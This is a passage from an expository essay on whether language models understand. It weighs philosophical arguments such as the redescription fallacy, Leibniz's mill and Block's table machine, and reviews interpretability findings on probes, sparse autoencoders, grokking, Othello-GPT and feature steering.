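*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) applies Marr's levels to language models. Attempts to explain what these models do still fall far short, even though engineers can write down every matrix multiplication and chose the training objective. Part of the reason is that two models of the same design go through the same list of operations even if only one has learned French, so the list doesn't show what a particular set of parameters makes a model do.

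### "Just" autocomplete and "just" ions

In *Going Whole Hog*, the philosophers Cappelen and Dever (2025) discuss "Just an X" sceptics, who describe the mechanism of a language model and conclude that the model is just that mechanism. One of their examples is Gary Marcus, who called such models "little more than autocomplete on steroids". Cappelen and Dever answer that Michael Jordan is a basketball player, but it doesn't follow that he is just a basketball player. A hundred-dollar bill is dyed cotton and linen, and it is also worth a hundred dollars. *Anna Karenina, a Book Like Any Other* makes the same point about a novel, which is ink on paper. It uses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's word "deepity" for a sentence with two readings, one true but trivial and the other important but false.

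The calculator is a better example than the banknote. A banknote is valuable because of how people treat it, so a sceptic could say that a chatbot understands only in the sense that its users treat it as if it did. But a calculator's carrying circuit works or fails regardless of what anyone thinks of it.

The most direct way to test the argument that a network can't understand because it only does matrix arithmetic is to apply the same reasoning to brains. Nerve cells send signals by letting ions cross their membranes, so one could tell a person, "You don't understand this sentence, you are only ions crossing membranes." Almost everyone rejects that inference. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, call this kind of reasoning the "Redescription Fallacy". They allow that such an argument could work if someone also showed that a system of that kind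 can't have the ability in question. *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* (2026) extends their point to consciousness. It adds that although all known conscious beings are biological, they also all live on Earth, and nobody concludes from this that consciousness is impossible elsewhere.

The comparison with brains shows that the inference is invalid as it stands, but it doesn't show that networks have minds. Heart muscle also works by moving ions across membranes, and the heart doesn't think. A description in terms of ions fits organs whether or not they think, and a description in terms of matrices may fit machines whether or not they think.

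People who say "it's just a machine" sometimes assume that cognition is by definition a human capacity. In *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025) grant that the argument from this definition is valid, but object that sciences often advance by extending a concept beyond its first use, as researchers did when they began to study self-awareness in animals.

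### Leibniz's mill

One premise that would rule out machine minds is that a machine's workings cannot explain perception. In section 17 of the *Monadology* (1714), Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz asked his readers to imagine a machine whose structure made it think and perceive, enlarged until they could walk into it as they would a mill. They would see parts pushing one another, but nothing that would explain a perception. Similarly, a visitor to an enlarged language model could inspect every multiplication and addition without finding a thought.

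Philosophers disagree about what the argument assumes. *Leibniz’s Mill Argument Against Mechanical Materialism Revisited* surveys three interpretations and adds a fourth to account for other passages in which the mill appears. If the argument is only that the visitor can't see how the parts could produce a perception, it rests on ignorance, as some critics have complained. Leibniz gave a stronger version in a letter of 1702. He held that to perceive is to represent many things in one simple subject. A machine is a collection of parts, and no arrangement of them makes a simple thing, so he concluded that no machine perceives.

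A visitor inside an enlarged calculator would see switches opening and closing, and nothing that looked like addition. But the visitor could discover that the calculator adds by following the carries, since addition is something the parts do together. Leibniz's mill is therefore a poor argument against abilities that consist in processing information in the right way, and whether understanding is such an ability is still in dispute. The argument is stronger against consciousness, because nobody has yet shown how to get from a description of parts to an experience. Leibniz meant the argument to apply to perception and consciousness, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Leibniz's Philosophy of Mind* explains.

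Leibniz thought that perception could not be a physical process in any machine or body, so the comparison with brains doesn't count against his view. His position is consistent, but people can't adopt it if they think that brains produce thoughts by physical means and that computers can't think because they are physical.

### Would a simpler explanation do?

A sceptic can grant that mental descriptions might be true and still see no reason to believe them. Arithmetic on the parameters and the prompt gives the probability of every possible next token, so adding a belief to that account would not improve any prediction. Psychologists who study animals have long followed a similar rule, Morgan's Canon, which tells them not to credit an animal with reasoning if a reflex or simple conditioning would explain what it did. People can also respond to a simple program as if it understood them. Joseph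 Weizenbaum's ELIZA, a program of the 1960s, imitated a psychiatrist by picking out words such as "father" and returning stock questions about them, yet his own secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private.

The argument also has a causal version. If the activations are enough to produce the next token, then either a belief plays no part in causing the token, or the token has two complete causes, which would be a strange coincidence.

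Cappelen and Dever reply to sceptics who claim that arithmetic explains everything a language model does. If "everything" includes understanding questions, they say, then the sceptic has admitted that the model understands. If it doesn't, the sceptic has assumed the conclusion. But a sceptic can avoid both problems by describing the behaviour neutrally, as printing certain words after certain prompts, and then asking why anyone should suppose that more is going on.

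Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues take that sceptic more seriously in *Deflating Deflationism* (2025). Two of the four researchers work at Google, which makes language models. They use "inflationism" for the view that at least some mental descriptions of language models are accurate, and "deflationism" for the view that none are. They examine arguments that appeal to a model's causal history, either its training or the mechanism behind a particular output. Some are meant to show that a mental explanation is unnecessary, and others that it is impossible.

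| | A mental explanation is unnecessary | A mental explanation is impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Because of the training | The model says it has experiences because it trained on people's descriptions of theirs. | Fluent text doesn't show understanding, because in training the model never shared thoughts with a listener. |
| Because of the mechanism | An apparent assertion is a successful prediction of the next token, so the model needs no beliefs to make it. | A model that avoids "pain" in a game feels none, because matrix multiplication involves no body and pain requires one. |

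An argument that a mental explanation is unnecessary must offer another explanation that is both incompatible with the mental one and better than it.

Grzankowski and colleagues doubt that the explanations usually compete. Most people accept that someone reached for a glass because of events in the nervous system and also because of thirst. A sceptic who thinks that the two kinds of explanation exclude each other has to reject thirst as an explanation too, or explain why they exclude each other only in machines. The causal argument has the same difficulty. A failed carry and the voltages both explain why the calculator returned 6, which is no coincidence, because the carry consists of voltages. Some philosophers accept the causal argument for people too and conclude that human beliefs cause nothing, which Grzankowski and colleagues consider a serious drawback.

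They then ask whether the debunking explanation would be better even if it did compete. It is simpler, but simplicity should decide only between explanations that are otherwise equally good, and they object that "it's just multiplying matrices" predicts nothing. The slogan does fit any output, but anyone with the parameters can do the arithmetic and find out exactly what the model will do. Still, each run gives only one answer and doesn't show what the answers have in common, just as the voltages behind one wrong sum don't show which other sums will go wrong.

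In a test that psychologists give to children, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the child has to say where Sally will look for it. Suppose a language model answers correctly. If it keeps track of what the characters believe, it should also cope with a new story in which someone has a false belief for a different reason. If it matches the wording to stories in its training data, small changes to the story should cause it to answer wrongly. Matrix arithmetic could do either, so the fact that the model runs on arithmetic gives no reason to prefer one explanation to the other.

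Grzankowski and colleagues accept that a debunking explanation probably does compete in one case, when a model reports feelings. A model trained on many human descriptions of pain and joy would produce similar sentences whether or not it felt anything, so its reports are weak evidence that it has experiences. By contrast, training on worked sums explains how a model came to give right answers without ruling out that it calculates them.

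Arguments that a mental explanation is impossible require stronger premises. In 2021 Emily Bender and three colleagues wrote that text from a language model has no communicative intent or model of the reader's state of mind behind it, because training never involved sharing thoughts with a listener. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that models could have learned to represent people's intentions from text that people wrote, or from later training in which people rank the model's answers. They offer no evidence that this happened, but the argument from training fails if it did, and nobody can rule that out without examining the trained model. Scientists also haven't settled whether consciousness requires a body.

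They conclude that people may ascribe beliefs and desires to language models in an undemanding sense, provided that the models turn out to have the internal states this requires. A belief in this sense is an internal state with a certain content and the right effects on behaviour. They are far more wary of ascribing consciousness.

### "It only predicts the next word"

*What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) gives a careful version of the most common argument from training. A model processes many sentences that connect slippery floors with falls, and it learns the connection as an association between words. When it then explains a fall by a slippery floor, it seems to have reasoned from an effect to its likely cause. Newer models write out chains of reasoning before they answer, but they produce these chains by the same mechanism, one token at a time. A sceptic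 can therefore explain the appearance of reasoning without supposing that the model considers any causes.

The description is partly out of date, because models go through several further stages of training. Hussain and colleagues point out that it is now often false to say that models train only on prediction, although prediction still took most of the data and computation in 2025. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, adds that the later stages change the same parameters that hold the model's knowledge and skills, rather than adding a thin filter on top of a pure predictor. Like Shanahan, Lin distinguishes the bare model from the system built around it. GeneGPT, which lets an older OpenAI model query genetics databases, scored 0.83 on a set of genomics questions, while models without such tools scored between 0 and 0.44. The underlying model still only predicted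 tokens, but some of those tokens were database queries. This shows that the training objective is a poor guide to what a system can do. GeneGPT's score is weak evidence of understanding, because the databases supplied many of the facts.

Even if a model were trained only to predict the next token, that task would cover a huge variety of problems, as Grzankowski and colleagues point out. Continuing "2 + 2 =" is an arithmetic problem, and continuing "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is a logic problem. Training rewards the right continuation, however the model arrives at it. For a short sum that appears thousands of times in the training data, remembering the answer is enough. The model can't remember the sum of two ten-digit numbers that nobody has ever added in print, but learning a method of addition would be one way to reduce the loss on such problems.

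Hussain and colleagues make fun of the argument by applying it to people. Natural selection favoured whatever left more offspring, so by the same reasoning humans are "just next-child producers". That doesn't mean humans can't think, because a simple objective can produce a complicated system. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* extends the comparison to individual brains, which, according to an influential theory in neuroscience, learn by predicting what the senses will deliver next. Someone solving an equation isn't thinking about having children or about their next sensation, even if natural selection and sensory prediction both shaped their brain.

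Hussain and colleagues admit that the comparison with evolution has limits. Our ancestors had to find food and compete with rivals, which may have favoured thinking more than training on text does. In 2024 Thomas McCoy and colleagues showed how training language models to predict text shapes what they do well and badly. Knowing the training objective therefore helps researchers guess where a model will fail, but they still have to test whether it does. Hussain and colleagues don't argue that language models think, and they don't object to critics who name a specific ability that the models lack and give reasons.

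### When the mechanism does count

This doesn't mean that only behaviour matters. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that could converse for an hour on any subject and yet "has the intelligence of a toaster". Its programmers have listed every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one side's replies are all sensible. When a person types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one and prints the next line. After the person replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences so far, and it repeats this process until the hour is over.

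If the machine makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun in advance. Block compares the machine to Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The grandmasters deserve the credit for his brilliant games. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it. He requires a certain richness in the processing, though he admits that he can't say exactly what that is. The processing doesn't have to resemble ours, and he would count Martians with quite different mental processes as intelligent.

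Nobody could build the table. Take a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and prompts exactly 20 tokens long. The number of different prompts is

50,000²⁰ ≈ 9.5 × 10⁹³

or about 10⁹⁴, which is some 10¹⁴ entries for every atom in the observable universe, on the usual estimate of 10⁸⁰ atoms. For an hour's conversation, Block mentions a figure of 10¹⁵⁰⁰. He replies that this doesn't matter, because he is attacking a definition of intelligence, and an imaginary counterexample is enough to refute a definition.

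The table's size matters for real networks because it means they can't work like Block's machine. Most strings of 20 tokens are gibberish, but the table would be too large even without them. Block's calculation arbitrarily assumes that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words. Google's 2023 model PaLM 2 has 340 billion parameters, according to Millière and Buckner, or one for about every 3,000 of those sentences. Google trained it on 3.6 trillion tokens, enough for at most 180 billion sentences of 20 tokens, or roughly one in 5,500. To respond sensibly to the rest, a model has to use features that many sentences share.

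That rules out a complete table, but a network could still answer many questions from memory. Block suggests that a hybrid with a smaller stock of conversations and some tricks like ELIZA's might do as well as most people in a long and boring test. The random-label experiments showed that training can also produce something close to a table. Millière and Buckner therefore propose treating the table machine as a null hypothesis, which researchers should accept until the evidence rules it out. A right answer counts for little if the question was in the training data, because the network may have memorized the answer.

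New results are harder to explain this way. Lin describes AlphaEvolve, which combines a language model with an evolutionary search and an automatic check on each candidate. On a set of 67 mathematical problems, it mostly rediscovered the best known solutions but improved on several. It couldn't have copied those improvements from its training data. The search and the check also contributed to them, so they are evidence about the whole system more than about the model inside it.

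Block imagined another machine that is closer to the slogan about arithmetic. It calculates the path of every particle in someone's body and so types exactly what that person would type. Block thinks that it wouldn't be intelligent either, though he says that this takes some discussion. This verdict is much less convincing than his verdict on the table, because the simulation has a counterpart for every step by which a person arrives at a reply, and the table leaves those steps out. The two sides disagree about whether a simulated step of thought is a step of thought. Philosophers such as John Searle, who hold that what a machine computes depends on an observer, would say that it isn't.

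For a real network, the useful question is which computation its arithmetic carries out. When it completes a sum, it may retrieve the answer, match the problem to similar ones, or represent the two numbers and add them. The parameters are the same whichever of these it does, so researchers have to find out what the activations represent and how changing them affects the answer. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that models that solve problems using internal representations are better candidates for having cognition, because most cognitive scientists think that people and animals solve problems that way.

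## What have researchers found inside trained networks?

Researchers can record every activation in a network, look for patterns, and change some of the numbers to see how the output changes. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, which Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) define in *Unboxing the Black Box* as studying a network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms that people can understand. Researchers have explained a few tiny networks nearly completely. Their explanations of large language models are much less complete, and they disagree about how much to trust the tools used to produce them.

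### Three tools

A probe is a small model that reads one property off a network's activations. The simplest kind computes a score

score = w·x + b

where x is the list of activations at some layer, and a positive score means that the input has the property. To choose w and b, researchers run the network on inputs whose properties they already know and train the probe on the resulting activations. The network's own parameters stay fixed.

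The small XOR network's hidden activations are (0,0) when both inputs are 0, (1,0) when exactly one input is 1, and (2,1) when both are 1. A probe with w = (0, 1) and b = −0.5 scores 0.5 when both inputs are 1 and −0.5 otherwise. When only one input is 1, no probe can identify which one, because the activations are the same either way.

If we add a third hidden unit, max(0, x1), and give it a weight of zero in the output, a probe can read the first input perfectly from this unit, yet the output doesn't depend on the unit. So a successful probe shows that the activations contain information, which the network may or may not use. A flexible probe can also compute the information itself, or memorise its training examples, as the image classifiers did with random labels. Researchers therefore test probes on new examples, and train the same kind of probe on a network with random parameters for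 comparison.

Interventions can show whether the network uses the information. With the input (1,1), the original network returns 0. If an experimenter overwrites its hidden activations with (1,0), it returns 1, as it does when only one input is 1. Overwriting the extra unit doesn't change the output. But an edit can also have no effect because the network has a second copy of the information elsewhere. Some edits also create activations that no input would produce. For example, setting only the second hidden unit to zero gives (2,0) and an output of 2, which reveals little about how the network normally computes XOR.

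For both methods, a researcher has to guess in advance what the network might represent. Looking at single units rarely helps, because many of them respond to several unrelated things, which researchers call polysemanticity. One likely reason is that a network has more properties to track than it has units. Suppose that two units track three properties by giving each one its own direction:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

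The activations (−1, 1.73) look meaningless unit by unit, but they are simply twice B.

A sparse autoencoder searches for such directions without any labels. It is a second network that takes in the activations x and tries to reproduce them:

f = max(0, Wx + b)
x̂ = Vf + d

The list f is usually much longer than x, and each entry is the strength of one feature. Training reduces the error |x − x̂|² plus a penalty on the sum of the strengths, so that only a few features are active for any one input. In the example, an autoencoder whose weights match the three directions turns (−1, 1.73) into (0, 2, 0). It is less accurate when several features are active together. If A and B both have strength 1, the activations are (0.5, 0.87), and the autoencoder computes strengths of (0.5, 0.5, 0), half the true values.

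Even a perfect autoencoder would return features labeled only by number. People or language models name each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most. Researchers can show that the network uses a feature only by intervening on it.

### Addition on a clock

On a 12-hour clock, five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. Mathematicians call this addition modulo 12. Each hour takes up 30°, so 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. The angles add up to 420°, which is a full turn plus 60°, the angle for 2.

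The same sum is possible using only the sine and cosine of each angle, thanks to two identities:

cos(A + B) = cos A·cos B − sin A·sin B
sin(A + B) = sin A·cos B + cos A·sin B

For 9, the cosine is 0 and the sine is −1. For 5, they are −0.87 and 0.5. The identities give a cosine of 0.5 and a sine of 0.87 for A + B, which are the values for 60°. To turn this back into an hour, we can give each candidate hour, with angle C, a score of cos(A + B − C). The score is 1 for two o'clock, 0.87 for one and three o'clock, and −1 for eight o'clock, which is opposite two o'clock.

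In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) found that a small transformer had learned this method for addition modulo 113. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 5 comes after 4. After training, its embeddings encoded each number a as cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w is a multiple of 2π/113. The next layers used the identities above to combine the two numbers, a and b, and the last step scored each possible answer c as cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest for the correct answer.

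The network mainly used five values of w: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times 2π/113. In effect it had five clocks, each with the numbers in a different order. With a single clock, the correct answer would score 1 and the closest wrong answers 0.998, which is nearly a tie. If all five clocks count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and no wrong answer scores more than 2.6.

Nanda and colleagues checked this explanation by removing parts of the computation. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the output made the network much worse, while deleting everything else made it slightly better, cutting an already tiny loss by 70 per cent. Removing the ten directions that carry the five sines and cosines to the output made the network do worse than guessing. The explanation is still an approximation. A formula with a single frequency accounted for most of the behaviour of 433 of the 512 units in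 the main hidden layer, but fitted the rest less well.

*Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes that networks without attention can add using an algorithm that doesn't rely on these identities. But *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the clock method in an image generator trained to add numbers shown as pictures.

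### Late generalisation

The adding network first memorised its training examples and learned the clock method much later. Power, Burda and colleagues were the first to report such delays, in *Grokking* (2022). They trained one network on half of the table for division modulo 97. Within 1,000 steps, it got nearly all the training examples right. After 100,000 steps, it still showed very little sign of being able to fill in the rest of the table, but by about a million steps it could do this almost perfectly. According to Beckmann and Queloz, a researcher discovered the effect after going on holiday without stopping a training run.

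Nanda and colleagues trained their network on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorised these, and after about 10,000 passes through the training pairs its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent. The researchers knew which frequencies the final network used, so they could test how much it already depended on them at earlier stages of training.

| Passes through the training pairs | Training pairs | Other pairs | Inside the network |
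|---|---|---|---|
| up to 1,400 | soon all correct | mostly wrong | memorised answers, no use of the five frequencies |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | correct | mostly wrong | the clock method gradually takes over |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | correct | rapid improvement | the memorised answers disappear |

The sudden improvement therefore came from a gradual change inside the network. For about 8,000 passes, it was changing from something like a lookup table into an algorithm, with almost no sign of this in its answers. A sceptic who tested it at pass 5,000 would have correctly reported that it couldn't add new pairs, but would not have noticed that it was learning to do so.

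Nanda and colleagues attribute the change to weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every weight a little at each step. The clock method works with smaller weights than the memorised answers need, so weight decay favours it. Their networks never generalised without weight decay or a similar constraint. Weight decay can't be the whole explanation, because the network in Power and colleagues' million-step run generalised without it. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, also found the effect in linear regression, so it isn't specific to neural networks. The networks that Power and colleagues trained on x³ + xy² + y modulo 97 only memorised and never generalised, even with 95 per cent of the table to learn from.

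### A network trained on Othello moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the player then turns the trapped discs over to their own colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the current colours of discs that may have been turned over several times.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer called Othello-GPT to predict the next move in the board game Othello. The training data consisted only of move lists, such as "E3, D3", from 20 million games of random legal moves, with each square as an arbitrary token. They gave the model neither the rules nor a picture of the board. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent before training.

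Li and colleagues then tested whether the network had memorised games. They trained another copy on games that never began with C5, one of Othello's four possible opening moves, and tested it on games that did. Only 0.02 per cent of its predictions in these unseen games were illegal.

They next trained probes to predict from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes, which compute w·x + b, were wrong at least 20 per cent of the time, hardly better than on a network with random parameters. Probes with a hidden layer had an error rate as low as 1.7 per cent, compared with about 25 per cent on the random network. The probes were equally flexible in both cases, so the information must have come from training.

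A year later, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) explained why the linear probes had failed. The network encodes whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, rather than whether it is black or white. Linear probes trained to read "mine", "yours" or "empty" were up to 99.6 per cent accurate, whereas linear probes for black and white reached 75 per cent.

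The difference arises because converting "mine" and "yours" to black and white requires an exclusive-or. A disc is black if it is "mine" and black is to move, or if it is "yours" and white is to move. No linear function can compute this from ownership and turn, for the same reason that the XOR network needs a hidden layer. A linear probe could still find the empty squares, about 53 per cent of the total, and guess the colour of the rest. It would then be right about 76 per cent of the time, close to the actual result. The original probes with a hidden layer could compute the exclusive-or themselves.

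Interventions show that the network uses the board state these probes find in its activations. Li and colleagues changed the activations until their probe's output for one disc switched to the other colour, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. The edit reduced the average number of errors, counting both missing and illegal moves, from 2.68 to 0.12. The edits worked even for boards that no legal game can reach, where the errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network can't have memorised the legal moves for those boards, because the boards never came up in training. Nanda and colleagues got equally good results by simply adding the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations.

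The network relies only partly on its internal board to find legal moves. In the second half of the game, it often computes the legal moves in an earlier layer than the first one where the whole board can be read. Most empty squares are legal moves by then, so simpler rules may be enough. But editing the internal board still changed the predicted moves late in the game, which suggests that the network uses the board and simpler rules at the same time.

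*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) presents such experiments as support for the idea that language models can learn the rules of a complex system. That fairly describes the Othello results, but Othello is played on a board of 64 squares with fixed rules, and the researchers knew exactly what to look for.

### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

Nobody has a complete list of what a large language model might represent, so researchers use sparse autoencoders to search for its features. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied them to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model made by their employer, Anthropic, and found millions of features. Anthropic reports that one of these is active when the input shows a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge or mentions it in English, Japanese, Chinese, Greek or some other languages. It also responds to descriptions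 that leave out the name, such as "the colored bridge in SF". A feature for bridges in general would respond to all these inputs too, as Beckmann and Queloz point out. But this feature reaches its highest values only for the Golden Gate Bridge.

Templeton and colleagues then fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum. When asked about its physical form, Claude normally answers that it is an AI and has none. With the feature turned up, it answered "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" and described its towers and cables. Anthropic briefly let the public talk to a version with the feature turned up, and Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* describes how the model's replies kept coming back to the bridge.

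This is good evidence that the feature can make the model produce text about the bridge, but weaker evidence about what the feature does in ordinary use, because ten times the maximum is far outside the normal range. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* also objects to the name, since the feature is usually active on text unrelated to the bridge and the label fits only its strongest activations. A participant in the discussion of that post suggests ignoring the weak activations, but the model might still use them for something else.

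The features also left out up to 35 per cent of the variation in the model activations that the autoencoders were trained on. The largest autoencoder had about 34 million features, but roughly two thirds of them were never active.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

A system can make accurate predictions without representing what causes the events it predicts. Johannes Kepler could predict where a planet would be next year because he knew that orbits are ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravitational force that also applied to falling objects. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a transformer would progress from predicting orbits to representing the force that explains them.

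Researchers trained a network with 109 million parameters on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. On new systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. They then trained it a little further to output the force on each planet. If the network had already represented the quantities that Newton's law of gravitation depends on, it should have needed few examples to learn this, but the forces it predicted were inaccurate even for our own solar system.

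For each of five samples of solar systems, Vafa and colleagues also searched for the formula that best fitted the forces the network predicted. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. They got a different formula from each sample, and none resembled Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance.

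The researchers also trained a model that received the masses, positions and velocities directly, and the forces it predicted did follow Newton's law. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the transformer, because a planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit and so the transformer could infer very little about it from the positions. This explains less well why the transformer's force predictions were poor along individual orbits, since the planet's mass stays the same along each one.

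Vafa and colleagues ran a similar test on Othello. They gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, and trained a network on a small sample of games with these labels. A network that relies on the board should give the same answer for different lists of moves that lead to the same board, and often different answers for different boards. On the first measure, a transformer already trained on Othello scored 0.70 and an untrained one scored 0.71. On the second, the trained one did worse, scoring 0.62 against 0.84. When the researchers trained networks to output the board itself, the networks often got squares wrong but in ways that left the legal moves unchanged. The researchers conclude that the networks recover just enough of the board to find the legal moves.

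This result is compatible with the earlier Othello experiments, because the two sets of experiments tested different things. The edits showed that information about the board controls the moves the network predicts, and predicting moves is the task it was trained for. Vafa and colleagues asked whether the network would build on that information when it learned a new task, and mostly it didn't.

In the follow-up *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) blame the failure with orbits on how Vafa and colleagues set up the task. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token, so the network had to learn which intervals were next to each other, and it learned this imperfectly. Liu and colleagues used ordinary coordinates instead, added noise during training, and varied how many past positions the network could use. They then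 trained linear probes for the force and the shape of the ellipse.

| Past positions available | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

A standard approximation explains the first row. If Δt is the time between positions, then

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

A network given only two positions lacks just the acceleration it needs to predict the next one. Acceleration is proportional to force, so the network can hardly predict well without computing something very similar to the force. Given a hundred positions, it can fit an ellipse and continue the curve, which gave better long-range predictions. The same type of network can therefore resemble Newton or Kepler, depending on how many positions it is given. Liu and colleagues used a simpler simulation than Vafa and colleagues,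 with the same gravitational strength for every orbit. They also relied on probes, so they showed that the force is present in the activations but did not test what happens when it is changed.

### Shortcuts and tangled representations

Networks may also solve problems with a large collection of narrow rules. Vafa and colleagues cite two studies from 2024, one on Othello and one on arithmetic, that describe their findings as "bags of heuristics". In the arithmetic study, Yaniv Nikankin and three colleagues traced the calculations of several language models to units that each respond to a simple pattern in the numbers. One unit might raise the probability of every answer between 250 and 300 when the two numbers being added are about the right size, and another might favour answers that end in 4. Together, such rules can pick out 274 without a general method of addition.

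In 2025, Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark found something closer to the clock method in some of the same models. These models represented numbers along a spiral and added them by combining angles. Both explanations may be partly right. Beckmann and Queloz argue that language models commonly run simple shortcuts and more general methods side by side, as Othello-GPT seems to do late in a game. If so, you can't tell from a right answer which method produced it, and a model may be reliable on some sums but not others.

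In 2025, Akarsh Kumar and three colleagues raised the concern that a network can produce the right output from a poorly organised internal representation. They studied small networks that each draw a single picture by taking in the coordinates of a point and returning its colour. Some came from a website where visitors had bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. The researchers then used gradient descent to train other networks to draw the same pictures, and these produced nearly identical images but worked differently inside. Changing a single weight in a bred network that drew a skull opened and closed the mouth, while changing a weight in the trained version tended to distort the whole picture. Kumar and colleagues call the trained networks' representations "fractured" and "entangled", and suspect that large models have them too.

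This shows that a correct output doesn't guarantee a well-organised network, but it is weak evidence about language models. Representing the mouth separately doesn't help a network that only has to draw one skull, but a separate representation of bridges could help a language model, because it encounters them in millions of different sentences.

### Tests on random networks

In 2025, Thomas Heap and three colleagues applied sparse autoencoders to transformers with random parameters, which had learned nothing. They used a language model to rate how easy the resulting features were to interpret, and the scores were similar to those for trained transformers. This is a reason to re-examine the features that sparse autoencoders find in trained networks.

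One reason is that a random network still passes on information about its input. The words "bridge" and "tunnel" produce different activations whatever the parameters are, so an autoencoder can find a feature for each word. Such a feature reflects the text rather than anything the network learned. The result therefore casts more doubt on the usual scores than on the bridge feature, which responds to pictures of bridges and to mentions of them in several languages. Nothing about random parameters would make the activations for those inputs similar.

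Another problem is that the features depend on the autoencoder. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders on the same activations from different random starts, and in one case only about 30 per cent of the features matched. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, list this among the method's known faults, along with duplicate features and features that split into narrower ones. If a second autoencoder finds mostly different features, it is hard to claim that the first revealed the model's true parts, though both sets may still be useful for predicting or changing what the model does.

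Barez and colleagues also review the whole field. They think people still do not understand how neural networks work and can't reliably control them, and that the gap between what models can do and what researchers can explain may grow. They consider it still an open question whether existing methods can work on the largest models.

### Symbolic structure

The features described so far indicate what is present in the input, but not how it is arranged. If a network represented a sentence by adding up one direction for each word, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would have the same representation. Older AI programs avoided this problem by using symbols in fixed positions, and critics have long doubted that lists of numbers could also represent arrangement.

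McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested whether networks learn such structure anyway. They used a formula from the 1990s that pairs each item, called a filler, with its position, called a role:

representation = W(f₁⊗r₁ + f₂⊗r₂ + …) + b

Here f₁ is a list of numbers for the first filler, r₁ is a list for its role, and ⊗ multiplies every number in one list by every number in the other. In the simplest case, A is 1, C is 3, and the roles are (1, 0) for first place and (0, 1) for second. Then CA becomes (3, 1) and AC becomes (1, 3), so the order is preserved.

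The researchers fitted this formula to the activations of a trained network, replaced the activations with the formula's output, and ran the rest of the network on it. They first tested ten small networks that had learned to reverse lists of letters. When the formula's roles recorded each letter's distance from both ends of the list, every network still reversed at least 99.98 per cent of new lists correctly. A version of the formula that ignored order failed badly, as expected for a task that depends on order.

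McCoy and colleagues report similar structure in seven language models, including GPT-OSS-20b, and show that it affects what a model does. When they edited a model's representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" to move "clever" to the role that describes the object, the model behaved as if it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". The formula also worked for new combinations. When fitted to sentences in which "scientist" was never the subject, it correctly predicted the representations of sentences in which "scientist" was the subject. A network that stored each pairing of word and position separately would not be so regular.

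This is some of the best evidence against the idea that networks contain only loose associations between words. But the researchers chose the possible roles in advance, and a formula with very detailed roles can succeed even if the network uses simpler ones. The researchers also explain what the representations look like, but not how the network computes them. McCoy and colleagues compare this to describing the structure of a feather without explaining how feathers grow.

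## When does an internal state count as a concept?

The mercury in a thermometer rises and falls with the temperature, but nobody thinks that a thermometer has the concept of temperature. People who have the concept can use it to choose a coat, be wrong about how warm a room is, conclude from a reading of −5 °C that the pond has frozen, and wonder how hot the Sun is. Philosophers have turned each of these abilities into a condition. Some conditions are meant to explain what makes an internal state represent something, and others what else a representation needs to count as a concept.

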